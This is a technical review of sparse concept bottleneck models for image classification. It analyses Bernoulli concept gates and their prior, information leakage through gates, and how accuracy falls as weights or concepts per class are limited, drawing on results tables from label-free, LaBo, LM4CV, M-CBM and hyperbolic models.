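For a gate with probability 0.2, a draw of $u=0.5$ gives a value of about 0.000001, and $u=0.9$ gives 0.9997. Only draws close to 0.8 give values in between, such as 0.35 for $u=0.79$. The temperature of 0.1 thus keeps most values near 0 or 1, while the formula still has a slope everywhere. One draw per image and training step is enough. The paper's formula has $\ln q_j$ in place of the log-odds. Taken literally, this would close even a gate with probability 1 in half of the draws.

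### Accuracy with and without gates

Each pair of accuracies below compares the gated model with a plain linear layer over the same CLIP similarities.

| Dataset | ResNet-50: no gates | ResNet-50: gates | Concepts on | ViT-B/16: no gates | ViT-B/16: gates | Concepts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.90 | 86.50 | 2.55% | 94.45 | 95.30 | 1.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.40 | 67.60 | 9.30% | 79.00 | 80.50 | 3.38% |
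| CUB | 64.70 | 72.26 | 21.3% | 75.10 | 79.50 | 13.4% |
| Places365 | 52.90 | 52.70 | 8.28% | 54.40 | 52.58 | 8.00% |
| ImageNet | 71.20 | 72.20 | 8.53% | 77.90 | 79.30 | 6.96% |

In eight of the ten comparisons, switching off most concepts raises accuracy, by as much as 7.6 points on CUB. Accuracy falls only on Places365, and it falls more with the stronger backbone.

### Whether the prior replaces a threshold

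Panousis and colleagues present the gates as a way to balance accuracy against sparsity without the ad hoc thresholds of label-free models. But π and β together set a threshold of their own. Suppose that turning on one gate, with the others unchanged, lowers the expected cross-entropy on an image by $g$. The part of the loss that depends on this gate is $-gq+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

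$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\frac{g}{\beta}.$$

The best $q$ exceeds one half when $g$ is greater than $\beta\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$, which is 0.00092 nats at the published settings. Raising the probability of the correct class from 90% to about 90.08% would be enough. Real gates share one linear map across all images, so they can't each reach their own optimum, but the formula shows how small a gain these settings require.

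It also shows that the model is usable mainly because β scales the prior's influence down by a factor of 10,000, a number that doesn't come from Bayesian theory. With the standard Bayesian value of β = 1 and the same π, even a concept that alone took an ImageNet prediction from a uniform guess to certainty would be on only 9% of the time.

In an appendix, Panousis and colleagues vary both settings on CUB with the ViT-B/16 backbone. The third column below gives the formula's result for each pair of settings.

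| π | β | Loss reduction needed for $q=0.5$ | Concepts on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00046 | 23.4% | 80.67 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00092 | 16.1% | 80.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 14.1% | 79.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00069 | 37.7% | 82.23 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0035 | 20.9% | 81.40 |
| 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0076 | 17.6% | 81.07 |

The share of active concepts ranges from 14% to 38%, and accuracy is 2.5 points higher at the top of that range than at the bottom. The learning rate also matters. It was apparently 0.005 for the first three rows and 0.001 for the last three, and the fourth row has far more active concepts than the first two despite a similar threshold. The third row contradicts the formula, since a β ten times smaller left slightly fewer concepts active. Because the settings don't change the count predictably, a designer who wants a particular number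 of active concepts has to search for it, as with λ.

The method does avoid using a fixed number of concepts for every image or class. Panousis and colleagues found concepts that were on for only one to three images of a class, and they argue that an L1 penalty would discard such information. But with about 30 training images per bird species, a concept that is on for only one image could just as well be noise.

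The original model draws random gates for a test image, so the same photograph can get a different explanation each time. In a follow-up by the same team, *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023), the model instead turns on every concept whose probability exceeds 0.05. A gate with a probability of 0.06 is then always on at test time, though it was off in 94% of its training draws. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) try a range of thresholds, retrain the final layer at each, and keep the threshold with the best combination of accuracy, sparsity and correct concepts.

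### Why accuracy can rise when concepts switch off

A linear layer normally fits its training data less well when it has fewer inputs. The gated model gains accuracy anyway, probably because its gates add information from the whole embedding, while the ungated layer receives only the similarities. On CUB with the ResNet-50 backbone, the final layer has 42,200 weights, and the map that computes the gate probabilities has about 216,000.

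The pattern of gains fits this explanation. CLIP's ResNet-50 embedding has 1,024 dimensions. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB have fewer concepts than that, so their concept similarities can't preserve the whole embedding, and gates raise accuracy by 4.2 to 7.6 points. On Places365 and ImageNet, which have more than 1,024 concepts, gates change accuracy by −0.2 and +1.0 points, respectively. This is weak evidence because the five datasets differ in many other ways, and selecting relevant concepts could also help by reducing noise.

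Gates could carry class information unrelated to the concepts' names. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves an extreme case for models that select input features with independent Bernoulli switches. If each input has one definite class and there are at least as many features as classes, the selector can encode the class by turning on at most one feature per example. In a bird model, the gate for "red beak" could open for every albatross, whatever its beak looks like. A large albatross weight on that concept and a similarity above zero would then be enough for the final layer to predict albatross. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses the term "bypass" for routes from the image to the predictor that go around the concept scores, and the gates seem to fit that description.

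The gates of Panousis and colleagues are less flexible than the selector in the proof, because each is a linear function of the embedding followed by a sigmoid. They may still be flexible enough, because linear functions of the embedding can identify most species. An ordinary linear classifier on the ViT-B/16 embedding reaches 81.9% on CUB, compared with 79.5% for the gated model.

Panousis and Marcos provide a partial test, using CUB's 312 annotated attributes as concepts. CLIP's scores barely detect these attributes. With the ViT-L/14 backbone, a present attribute outscores an absent one only 56.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A linear attribute predictor they trained on the annotations reaches 85.9%. The table compares learned gates with simple rules that leave about the same number of concepts on. Precision is the share of active concepts that the annotations mark as present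 in the photograph.

| Concept scores | How concepts are selected | Concepts on | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 16 highest scores | 16 | 34.2% | 19% |
| CLIP | Bernoulli gates | 14 | 76.4% | 18% |
| Trained predictor | scores above 0.7 | 10 | 46.9% | 77% |
| Trained predictor | Bernoulli gates | 11 | 77.5% | 54% |

With CLIP scores, gates raise accuracy by 42 points, but the selected concepts are no more correct. With the trained predictor, gates raise accuracy by 31 points, and the share of correct concepts falls by 23 points. The gates evidently select concepts more for helping separate the classes than for being visible in the image. These results don't show whether the on/off pattern itself encodes the class or whether the gates pick out scores that happen to be informative. Setting every similarity to 1 and retraining the final layer would distinguish the two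 explanations, because only the gates could then carry information. None of these papers reports that experiment.

Outside concept models, *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions* (2024) describes how to avoid leakage by choosing features step by step without access to the full set. In a concept model, that would mean choosing each next concept from the scores of those already chosen, not from the embedding.

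### Gates on two levels

The coarse-to-fine model offers clearer evidence that gates pass on class information. Its high level compares the whole image with the class names. Its low level cuts the image into 16 patches, compares each patch with attributes such as wing color, and takes each class's highest score over the patches. Both levels have Bernoulli gates and predict the class. A mask links the levels, so that a low-level attribute counts only if it belongs to a class name whose gate is on. On CUB and the scene dataset SUN, an attribute counts for more if it belongs to many such class names.

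| Low-level accuracy | CUB | SUN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on patch embeddings | 47.80 | 46.00 | 62.85 |
| Attributes, no gates | 39.05 | 37.00 | 49.20 |
| Attributes, gates but no link | 59.62 | 42.30 | 58.20 |
| Attributes, gates and link | 73.20 | 57.10 | 78.45 |

The low level uses the same patches with and without the link, so the mask must account for the gains of 14 to 20 points. Panousis and colleagues describe the mask, which comes from gates on class names, as context. A person also interprets a furry texture differently once they know that the animal is a dog. The low-level explanation lists attributes but doesn't show how much the whole-image gates had already determined the decision.

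The link also brings the active attributes closer to the annotations. On CUB, the Jaccard index (the number of attributes both active and annotated, divided by the number that are either) is 17.6% for the linked model, compared with 9.5% for a single-level gated model. On SUN it rises only from 15.7% to 16.8%. The linked model has an advantage in this comparison because it receives a list of each class's attributes, which the single-level model lacks.

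The gates only partly track CLIP similarity. High-level gates are on more often for concepts with higher similarity, but low-level gates are on most often at intermediate similarities. On some images, even the high level turns on more of its low-similarity concepts than of its high-similarity ones.

### Other ways to make concept activity sparse

The Bernoulli prior turns out to be close to a plain count. Rearranging the KL term gives

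$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=q\ln\frac1\pi+(1-q)\ln\frac{1}{1-\pi}-H(q),$$

where $H(q)$ is the gate's entropy, a measure of its randomness. For a small π, the middle term is almost zero. The penalty is then a fixed price for each gate expected to be on, minus a bonus for gates that stay undecided.

Panousis and Marcos compared it with two alternatives, both with gates computed from the embedding. One puts an L1 penalty on the gate values. The other, an L0 penalty, charges for the expected number of nonzero gates. It uses the Hard Concrete distribution, which stretches the relaxed gate values to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clips them to between 0 and 1, so that exact zeros occur during training. These are the results on CUB with ViT-L/14, each at its selected threshold:

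| Penalty | CLIP scores: concepts on | Accuracy | Precision | Trained predictor: concepts on | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 | 68.8% | 18% | 18 | 77.3% | 47% |
| L0 | 51 | 83.2% | 15% | 49 | 80.0% | 34% |
| Bernoulli | 14 | 76.4% | 18% | 11 | 77.5% | 54% |

Most of the differences in accuracy come from the number of active concepts. At similar sparsity, the three penalties gave similar accuracy, so the Bayesian derivation has no clear accuracy advantage. The Bernoulli gates had somewhat better precision in most settings, though L1 had better precision with CLIP scores on SUN. The most accurate model in the table uses the less reliable concept scores, and about 85% of its active concepts are wrong.

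*Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models* (Semenov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2024) makes concepts compete. It inserts a square trainable matrix between the CLIP similarities and the final layer and trains it with a contrastive loss, which rewards matching pairs over mismatched ones. The loss uses the Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the logarithms of the scores, divides by a temperature and applies a softmax. Without the noise, scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are unchanged at temperature 1 but become about 0.994, 0.006 and 0.0001 at temperature 0.1. A low temperature therefore pushes the output toward one dominant concept, whereas Bernoulli gates can all be on at once.

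Class labels train only the final layer. Their gradients never reach the inserted matrix, so class information cannot shape the concept outputs through those gradients. The final layer stays dense, and Semenov and colleagues leave combining their method with a sparse final layer for later work.

With ViT-L/14, their Sparse-CBM reaches 80.02% accuracy on CUB, compared with 67.04% for the same design with an ordinary contrastive loss and 79.29% for a linear classifier on the CLIP embedding. On ImageNet it reaches 71.61%, about 12 points below the linear classifier. It beats the published label-free results on three of five datasets, but those results used smaller backbones.

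When Panousis and Marcos retested Sparse-CBM with the CUB attributes, its predictions depended on many concepts. They counted a concept as active if its contribution to the predicted class exceeded a threshold, and raised the threshold step by step. Accuracy fell from 63.7% with nearly all 312 concepts active to 24.9% with about 22. A label-free model in the same test still had 73.5% accuracy with about 19. Panousis and Marcos caution that the designers intended these models for larger, generated vocabularies. Even so, a loss that favors peaked outputs evidently doesn't guarantee that a few concepts are enough for the decision.

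### Which concepts stay on when training is repeated

Gated models reach nearly the same accuracy and sparsity when retrained with different random seeds. Over ten seeds on CUB, the high level of the coarse-to-fine model averaged 79.5% accuracy (standard deviation 0.15 points) with 52% of its concepts on (standard deviation 1 point). Panousis and Marcos found similarly small variation over five seeds. Neither result shows whether the same concepts are on in each run.

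Willi and colleagues checked this for a model that separates real photographs from AI-generated ones. They used the gates of Panousis and colleagues, again with π = β = 0.0001, and two vocabularies: 168 photographic attributes, such as "heavy vignetting", and 3,498 general descriptions. Across seeds, the sets of the 30 top concepts had an average Jaccard index of about 0.24, so two runs shared about 12 of the 30. Chance would give about five if the test used the smaller vocabulary. Willi and colleagues therefore interpret recurring families of concepts and treat any single list as one example among several.

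Their test of β used photographs paired with generated images of the same content. They measured accuracy by mean average precision, which is 1 when the model ranks every generated image above every real one.

| β | Concepts on per image | Mean average precision | Largest absolute weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 72.6 | 0.84 | 6 |
| 0.0001 | 13.7 | 0.88 | 13 |
| 0.0003 | 6.7 | 0.87 | 21 |
| 0.001 | 1.8 | 0.84 | 32 |
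| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 51 |

Here the number of active concepts falls steadily as β rises, unlike on CUB. But performance hardly changes even when the average image has only 0.2 active concepts. Willi and colleagues penalized large weights only very lightly, so the final layer's weights can grow to compensate for the closing gates. Many gates whose probabilities are too small to count as active probably still affect the score through these large weights. Willi and colleagues conclude that the number of active concepts is only an approximate measure of an explanation's complexity. A stronger penalty on $W$ would limit how much the weights can compensate, but it would add one more setting to tune.

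## How much accuracy is lost as weights are removed

A sparse concept model can lose accuracy at two points. The concept layer may drop information that the embedding contained, and the final layer then ignores most of the concept scores. A comparison between the finished model and an ordinary network mixes the two losses. Oikarinen and colleagues also trained label-free models with dense final layers, so their results allow the losses to be separated:

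| Dataset | Dense layer, no concepts | Dense layer on concepts | Sparse layer on concepts | Lost to the concept layer | Lost to sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80 | 87.50 | 86.40 | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10 | 67.93 | 65.13 | 2.17 | 2.80 |
| CUB | 76.70 | 74.25 | 74.31 | 2.45 | −0.06 |
| Places365 | 48.56 | 48.25 | 43.68 | 0.31 | 4.57 |
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.09 | 71.95 | 2.04 | 2.14 |

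The sparse layers keep 25 to 35 weights per class. On ImageNet, setting more than 99% of the weights to zero lowers accuracy by about two points. On CUB, the accuracy gap is 0.06 points, well within the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.29 points).

The 2.04-point drop in ImageNet accuracy with the concept layer probably comes from how the dense layer on concepts was trained. The model computes 4,505 concept scores from an embedding of 2,048 numbers, so the scores can retain everything that a linear layer could read from the embedding. A dense layer on concepts could therefore, in principle, reproduce the predictions of a sparse layer fitted directly to the embedding, which reached 74.35%. The dense layer scored slightly lower, and that shortfall must come from its training.

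One likely reason is that the original network's final layer was trained together with the backbone, while the label-free layer is trained on one saved embedding per image. The ImageNet backbone came with no final layer for scenes, so the Places365 baseline was presumably also a layer fitted afterwards, and the concept layer lowers accuracy on Places365 by only 0.31 points. If this is right, the best dense layer on ImageNet concepts would score at least 74.35%, and sparsity reduces ImageNet accuracy by at least 2.4 points.

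### Why Places365 loses most and CUB loses nothing

The ImageNet layer keeps a smaller share of its weights than the Places365 layer but loses less than half as much accuracy, so the share of weights kept doesn't explain the differences in accuracy loss.

Classifying scenes seems to require many concepts that each contribute a little. Places365 has separate classes for "mountain" and "mountain snowy", and in the label-free model "a high elevation" counts toward both, so the model needs other concepts to tell them apart. This fits the results of Schrodi and colleagues, whose ungated models needed about 46 concepts to cover 95% of the predicted class's score on Places365, but only 9 on ImageNet and 6 on CUB.

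The Places365 model also has enough data to make use of many small weights. Its dense layer has about 804,000 weights trained on more than a million images, while the dense CUB layer has 42,200 weights trained on only about 5,900. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the CUB result to overfitting, meaning that the dense layer fits chance patterns in the training images that don't recur in the test images, so removing the weights that encode them doesn't reduce test accuracy.

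This doesn't show that zero weights are better than small ones. A dense layer with a well-chosen L2 penalty would also overfit less, and it might be more accurate than both CUB layers in the table. Sparse layers are rarely more accurate than even ordinary dense ones. Wong and colleagues compared the two on eight image and text tasks, and the sparse layer was more accurate on only one, detecting insulting comments (77.14% against 72.72%).

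Overfitting could be a greater danger in models that learn classes in phases. Javadi and colleagues train their final layer partly on artificial concept scores, adapted from images of other classes. A dense layer has more weights to fit details left over from the wrong class. Sparsity might therefore reduce accuracy less there than in ordinary training, or even increase it.

### What the backbone was trained on

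Sparse layers without concepts help show where the loss comes from. Wong and colleagues found that about 20 of the 2,048 features in their ImageNet network were enough per class for good accuracy, and the sparse layer they selected lost only 1.8 points. On Places-10, a ten-class subset of Places365, accuracy fell further, from 83.30% to 77.40%.

The two losses come from different levels of sparsity, because Wong and colleagues chose layers by validation accuracy rather than by a fixed number of weights. The Places-10 layer appears to use at most ten features per class. Its ten largest weights per class give the same accuracy as the whole layer, and the remaining weights do no better than chance.

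Oikarinen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their own backbones, again with 25 to 35 weights per class. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on CUB and 1.8 on ImageNet, but by 5.8 on CIFAR-10, 10.1 on Places365 and 11.8 on CIFAR-100. Only the backbones for CUB and ImageNet had been trained to recognize the classes in their dataset. They used CLIP's ResNet-50 for the CIFAR datasets and the ImageNet network for Places365.

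Five datasets differ in many ways, so this could be a coincidence. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* provides a better test, because its comparison uses the same type of backbone for every dataset. The paper calls that backbone a ResNet-50, and its dense accuracies on the CIFAR datasets match those of CLIP's version almost exactly. These are the results for layers without concepts, at about 30 weights per class:

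| Dataset | Backbone | Dense layer | Sparse layer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 76.70 | 75.96 | 0.74 |
| CUB | CLIP ResNet-50 | 71.00 | 53.34 | 17.66 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.35 | 1.78 |
| ImageNet | CLIP ResNet-50 | 73.14 | 57.03 | 16.11 |

On both datasets, sparsity reduces accuracy only a little with a backbone trained on the task, but a lot with CLIP. A network trained to classify images into 1,000 classes can develop features that are each highly informative about a few of those classes. CLIP learned to match images with captions of all kinds, so the evidence for any one class is likely to be spread over many of its features. A layer with 30 weights per class can't combine all that evidence the way a dense layer can.

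With CLIP, concept scores are better inputs for a sparse layer than raw features. Across two CLIP backbones and five datasets, a sparse label-free model beat a sparse layer on the raw features in all ten cases, by 0.6 to 9.0 points. With the backbones trained on CUB and ImageNet, the sparse layer on raw features was more accurate, by 1.7 and 2.4 points respectively. GPT-3 wrote the concept list class by class, so every class should have some concepts that distinguish it. Such concepts help when the backbone's features are not already aligned with the classes, but add little when training has aligned them.

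### Accuracy at five weights per class

Thirty weights per class are still a lot to read. Srivastava and colleagues therefore proposed measuring accuracy at NEC levels of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. They prune a layer to each level exactly, then report accuracy at NEC 5 (ANEC-5) and the average over all six levels (ANEC-avg).

They applied it to the label-free model and two others that also depend on CLIP, LaBo and LM4CV. LaBo uses an optimization procedure to choose concepts from a language model's suggestions and scores them with CLIP. LM4CV learns a small set of vectors in CLIP's embedding space for the task, then names each vector after the nearest concept that a language model suggested.

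The published average includes the level of five. Averaging only the levels from 10 to 30 shows more clearly how much accuracy is lost in the last step, from 10 to five. All models below use CLIP's ResNet-50, and the second column repeats the results that *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* reports for dense layers without concepts.

| Dataset | Dense, no concepts | Label-free: 5 | Label-free: 10–30 | LaBo: 5 | LaBo: 10–30 | LM4CV: 5 | LM4CV: 10–30 |
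|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.55 | 84.05 | 85.71 | 78.69 | 82.72 | 53.72 | 72.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.19 | 56.52 | 63.38 | 44.82 | 57.25 | 14.64 | 41.11 |
| CUB | 71.00 | 31.35 | 56.97 | 41.97 | 62.73 | 3.63 | 17.57 |
| ImageNet | 73.14 | 52.88 | 64.11 | 24.27 | 49.78 | 3.77 | 31.23 |

With five weights per class, the label-free model loses more accuracy as the number of classes grows. It is 4.5 points below the dense layer with 10 classes, 13.7 points with 100 and 20.3 points with 1,000. Five concepts can easily separate a truck from nine other classes, but with 1,000 classes there are many more similar ones to rule out.

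CUB is an exception to this pattern, since accuracy falls by nearly 40 points even though it has only 200 classes. Its classes are all bird species, and most share any given attribute with dozens of others. CUB also had only about one concept per class in the original label-free models (211 concepts for 200 species), compared with 4.5 for ImageNet and nearly 13 for CIFAR-10.

A larger vocabulary doesn't by itself improve accuracy. When Oikarinen and colleagues turned off their concept filters one at a time, most of the ImageNet vocabularies had between 4,380 and 5,347 concepts, and accuracy stayed between 71.88% and 71.93%. Without the filter for near-duplicates, the vocabulary grew to 6,515 concepts and accuracy fell to 70.90%. They also couldn't make this layer as sparse as the others. They suspect that GLM-SAGA found a worse solution with so many concepts.

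Each class needs a few relevant concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried replacing GPT-3's concept list with one from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. Accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points on four datasets but fell to 2.19% on CUB, because ConceptNet has no useful concepts for names like "Groove billed Ani".

LaBo does better than the label-free model on CUB, possibly because some of its phrases nearly reveal the class. In one explanation that Srivastava and colleagues print, the phrase "closely related to the goldfinch" contributes most. The label-free model deletes concepts whose text embeddings are too similar to a class name, which should remove many such phrases.

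### Whether the protocol is fair to LM4CV

LM4CV's results, which look very poor, measure something different from the others. Its final layer is dense, so every class uses every concept, and it can reach an NEC of 5 only if the whole model has five concepts. On ImageNet, LM4CV and the label-free model then both have 5,000 nonzero weights, but the label-free model can use a different five concepts for each class, while in LM4CV all 1,000 classes have to be separated with the same five scores.

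Srivastava and colleagues see this as a real weakness of dense layers, which connect each class to irrelevant concepts as well as relevant ones. That view is reasonable for someone who reads one class at a time. But they didn't treat the models alike. They fitted a sparse layer to LaBo's concept scores because LaBo has no method of its own for controlling NEC. Doing the same with a larger LM4CV vocabulary would have tested LM4CV's concepts instead of its choice of final layer.

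A limit on the total vocabulary would reverse the advantage. An LM4CV model with an NEC of 5 has five concepts to check in total, while the label-free model has up to several thousand. Sparse layers also lose accuracy under such a limit. With only 50 raw features, the ImageNet layer of Norrenbrock and colleagues reached 44.8% accuracy before they retrained the backbone.

Shrinkage also causes part of the accuracy loss at five weights, because the protocol doesn't refit the remaining weights. On raw ImageNet features, Norrenbrock and colleagues gained about four points just by pruning a less penalized layer. Concept models might gain a similar amount from refitting, which would take little compute because it leaves the concepts unchanged.

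### Better concept scores help most at small budgets

De Santis and colleagues tried to reduce the loss by choosing concepts that the backbone already represents. Their model, M-CBM, starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few active units. Each unit is a candidate concept. GPT-4.1 names the concept based on the images that activate the unit most, then labels up to about 1,000 images for its presence. The concept layer learns from these labels.

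The comparison covers M-CBM and three other models. DN-CBM also uses a sparse autoencoder, but only on CLIP embeddings, and names each unit after the nearest text embedding. The version of VLG-CBM used here checks every image for every concept, which would have taken about 300 GPU-days on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy at an NCC of 5 with 95% coverage, and average accuracy over the same six levels as in the ANEC protocol. For ISIC2018, the figures are balanced accuracy, which gives every diagnosis equal weight.

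| Model | CUB: 5 | CUB: average | ISIC2018: 5 | ISIC2018: average | ImageNet: 5 | ImageNet: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free | 58.08 | 71.09 | 64.29 | 67.30 | 62.20 | 69.08 |
| DN-CBM (ViT-B/16) | 48.12 | 66.19 | 42.47 | 53.56 | 60.23 | 69.98 |
| VLG-CBM, all images | 69.12 | 72.25 | 64.63 | 70.80 | – | – |
| M-CBM | 73.70 | 74.18 | 70.14 | 71.54 | 72.18 | 73.64 |

The original networks score 76.67% on CUB, 75.37% on ISIC2018 and 76.15% on ImageNet. At an NCC of 5, M-CBM scores three to about five points lower, a far smaller loss than the label-free model's. This comparison is the most informative because both models use the same backbones on CUB and ImageNet. DN-CBM can use only CLIP, so part of its deficit must come from a backbone that was not trained on the task.

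On CUB, M-CBM beats the label-free model by 15.6 points at an NCC of 5, but by only 0.6 points on average at NCCs from 10 to 30. On ImageNet, the advantage shrinks from 10.0 points to 3.5. With only five concepts per class, each concept score has to be useful on its own, because the final layer can't combine many mediocre scores into a good class score as it can with more concepts.

De Santis and colleagues also repeated the experiment with InternVL3.5, an open model weaker than GPT-4.1 that produced vaguer names and less reliable labels. On ImageNet, accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell from 72.18% to 56.76%, while the average over the higher levels fell only from 73.9% to 71.2%. Many names were nearly the same, which also reduced the number of concepts from 2,648 to 1,768, so label quality may not account for the whole loss. On CUB and ISIC2018, accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell by only 2.3 and 0.9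 points, respectively.

An NCC of 5 is a looser limit than an NEC of 5. At an NEC of 5, M-CBM scores 72.54% on CUB and 71.23% on ImageNet, about one point less than in the table. These are the figures to compare with other models' ANEC results. They don't show whether the concept scores detect the named concepts or something else that identifies the class.

### Fixed budgets up to 100 concepts

Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) measured accuracy over a wider range of budgets in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*. Hyperbolic space has much more room far from its center than ordinary flat space, so it suits tree-like hierarchies such as "animal", "dog" and "poodle". Their backbone, a relative of CLIP, places images and text in this space. Each concept has a cone, which is wide for general concepts and narrow for specific ones. An image's concept score depends on how deep inside the cone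 the image lies, and is zero outside a cutoff. An elastic-net layer with α = 0.99 then predicts the class from these scores.

They cite the NEC measure but describe the budget as a number of active concepts. SUN397 is a dataset of scenes in 397 classes. "20M" and "400M" are the numbers of images each backbone was trained on.

| Dataset | Model | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | Best at any budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
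| CIFAR-100 | Hyperbolic, 20M | 44.3 | 54.4 | 60.9 | 69.7 | 71.8 | 72.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP, 20M | 39.7 | 48.9 | 55.4 | 60.6 | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP, 400M | 28.0 | 58.0 | 63.9 | 64.7 | 67.0 | 71.3 |
| SUN397 | Hyperbolic, 20M | 49.3 | 58.3 | 65.7 | 69.9 | 71.3 | 72.3 |
| SUN397 | CLIP, 20M | 45.8 | 53.4 | 61.3 | 67.0 | 68.6 | 70.5 |
| SUN397 | CLIP, 400M | 40.0 | 48.0 | 58.8 | 64.4 | 66.8 | 79.0 |
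| ImageNet | Hyperbolic, 20M | 17.9 | 34.6 | 44.2 | 52.3 | 56.8 | 58.1 |
| ImageNet | CLIP, 20M | 7.7 | 15.3 | 30.7 | 47.3 | 53.7 | 55.3 |
| ImageNet | CLIP, 400M | 17.4 | 34.0 | 51.8 | 52.6 | 54.0 | 73.8 |

The hyperbolic model does best at almost every small limit on the number of concepts, even against a CLIP trained on 20 times as many images. To isolate the effect of the concept scores, Uyterlinde and colleagues kept the hyperbolic backbone but replaced the cone-based scores with ordinary similarities. With five concepts, accuracy fell from 44.3% to 25.6% on CIFAR-100, from 49.3% to 34.3% on SUN397 and from 17.9% to 10.2% on ImageNet. Without a limit, accuracy with the two kinds of score differed by 2.7 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.2 on the other two datasets. As with M-CBM, better scores mainly reduce the accuracy lost to sparsity and hardly raise the accuracy of the unrestricted model.

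The baselines are weaker than their name implies, though. Uyterlinde and colleagues call the CLIP models label-free, but describe them as scoring concepts by plain cosine similarity, with no learned parts. The original label-free model learns a concept layer. With that layer and CLIP's ResNet-50, Srivastava and colleagues obtained accuracies of 56.52% on CIFAR-100 and 52.88% on ImageNet at an NEC of 5. Both figures are higher than the hyperbolic model's, and the ImageNet figure is about three times as high. The comparison is rough because the backbones and concept lists differ, but it leaves little reason to think that hyperbolic scores beat a learned concept layer at small budgets.

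Some of the curves also look too uneven to reflect only the number of concepts. On CIFAR-100, the larger CLIP gains 30 points of accuracy between 5 and 10 concepts and less than one between 20 and 50. On ImageNet, it gains almost 18 points between 10 and 20 concepts, barely two between 20 and 100, and nearly 20 beyond 100. Such jumps would be unsurprising if the layers came from widely spaced points on a path and were then heavily pruned.

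### Where the curves bend

For the original label-free design, combining results from two papers gives a rough curve for each dataset. Srivastava and colleagues report the accuracies at five weights and at 10 to 30, and Oikarinen and colleagues report the rest. Both used CLIP's ResNet-50 for the CIFAR datasets and backbones trained on the task for CUB and ImageNet.

| Dataset | 5 per class | Average of 10–30 | 25–35 per class | Dense |
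|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.05 | 85.71 | 86.40 | 87.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.52 | 63.38 | 65.13 | 67.93 |
| CUB | 53.51 | 72.23 | 74.31 | 74.25 |
| ImageNet | 60.30 | 69.44 | 71.95 | 74.09 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls by only 3.5 points between a dense layer and one with five weights per class, so any steep drop must come below five. On CIFAR-100, accuracy falls by 2.8 points between a dense layer and one with about 30 weights per class, and by another 8.6 points when the number is reduced to five.

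CUB has the sharpest bend. Its accuracy is flat down to about 30 weights per class, then drops by almost 21 points by five weights. If accuracy at 15 to 30 weights is never above 74.3%, it must be at least 64% at ten weights for the average to reach 72.23%. In that case, at least half of the drop falls between ten weights and five. A designer who wants short explanations for this model would therefore get much better accuracy with ten concepts per species than with five.

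On ImageNet, too, most of the accuracy loss comes at the low end. Accuracy falls by 2.1 points at about 30 weights per class and by another 11.7 at five. Raw features lose even more at that end. A sparse layer on the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 beats the label-free model by 2.4 points at about 30 weights per class. At five, Norrenbrock and colleagues measured 58.0% for raw features, slightly below the label-free model's 60.30%. Concepts written for particular classes seem to help more as the number of weights falls.

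For Places365, the bend in the accuracy curve lies above 30 weights per class, since the label-free model still gains 4.6 points when its layer becomes dense. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*, which uses a different kind of final layer, also finds the clearest improvement on Places365 when the NEC is raised from 30 to 50, to 100 and then to the full vocabulary, although accuracy rises only slightly overall. On SUN397, the other scene dataset, the hyperbolic model gains 4.2 points between 20 and 50 concepts and only 1.4 between 50 and 100.

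Where each curve bends depends on the model as well as the dataset. M-CBM's accuracy on CUB barely drops down to an NCC of 5, where it is 73.70%, compared with an average of 74.3% at the higher levels. On ImageNet it loses less than two points over the same range. The hyperbolic model, whose backbone was not trained on the ImageNet classes, still gains 4.5 points on ImageNet between 50 and 100 concepts. A budget that suits one model can therefore be far too small for another on the same images, so it helps to plot a model's accuracy curve before choosing its budget.

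A single limit on the number of concepts also applies equally to easy and hard images. AnyBottle uses more concepts for hard images, so its average count depends on the share of easy images in the test set. Comparing it with a model at a fixed NEC requires the full distribution of counts as well as the average.

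## What accuracy at a given sparsity shows about the concepts

A model can classify well with concepts that have nothing to do with the images. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023), which introduced LM4CV, Yan, Wang and colleagues made up "concepts" for CUB by combining one to five random English words. They scored each bird photograph against these phrases with CLIP and trained a dense final layer on the scores. With 512 phrases, the random phrases did as well as attributes written by GPT-3. Halving the number lowered accuracy only slightly, but with 64 phrases it dropped sharply.

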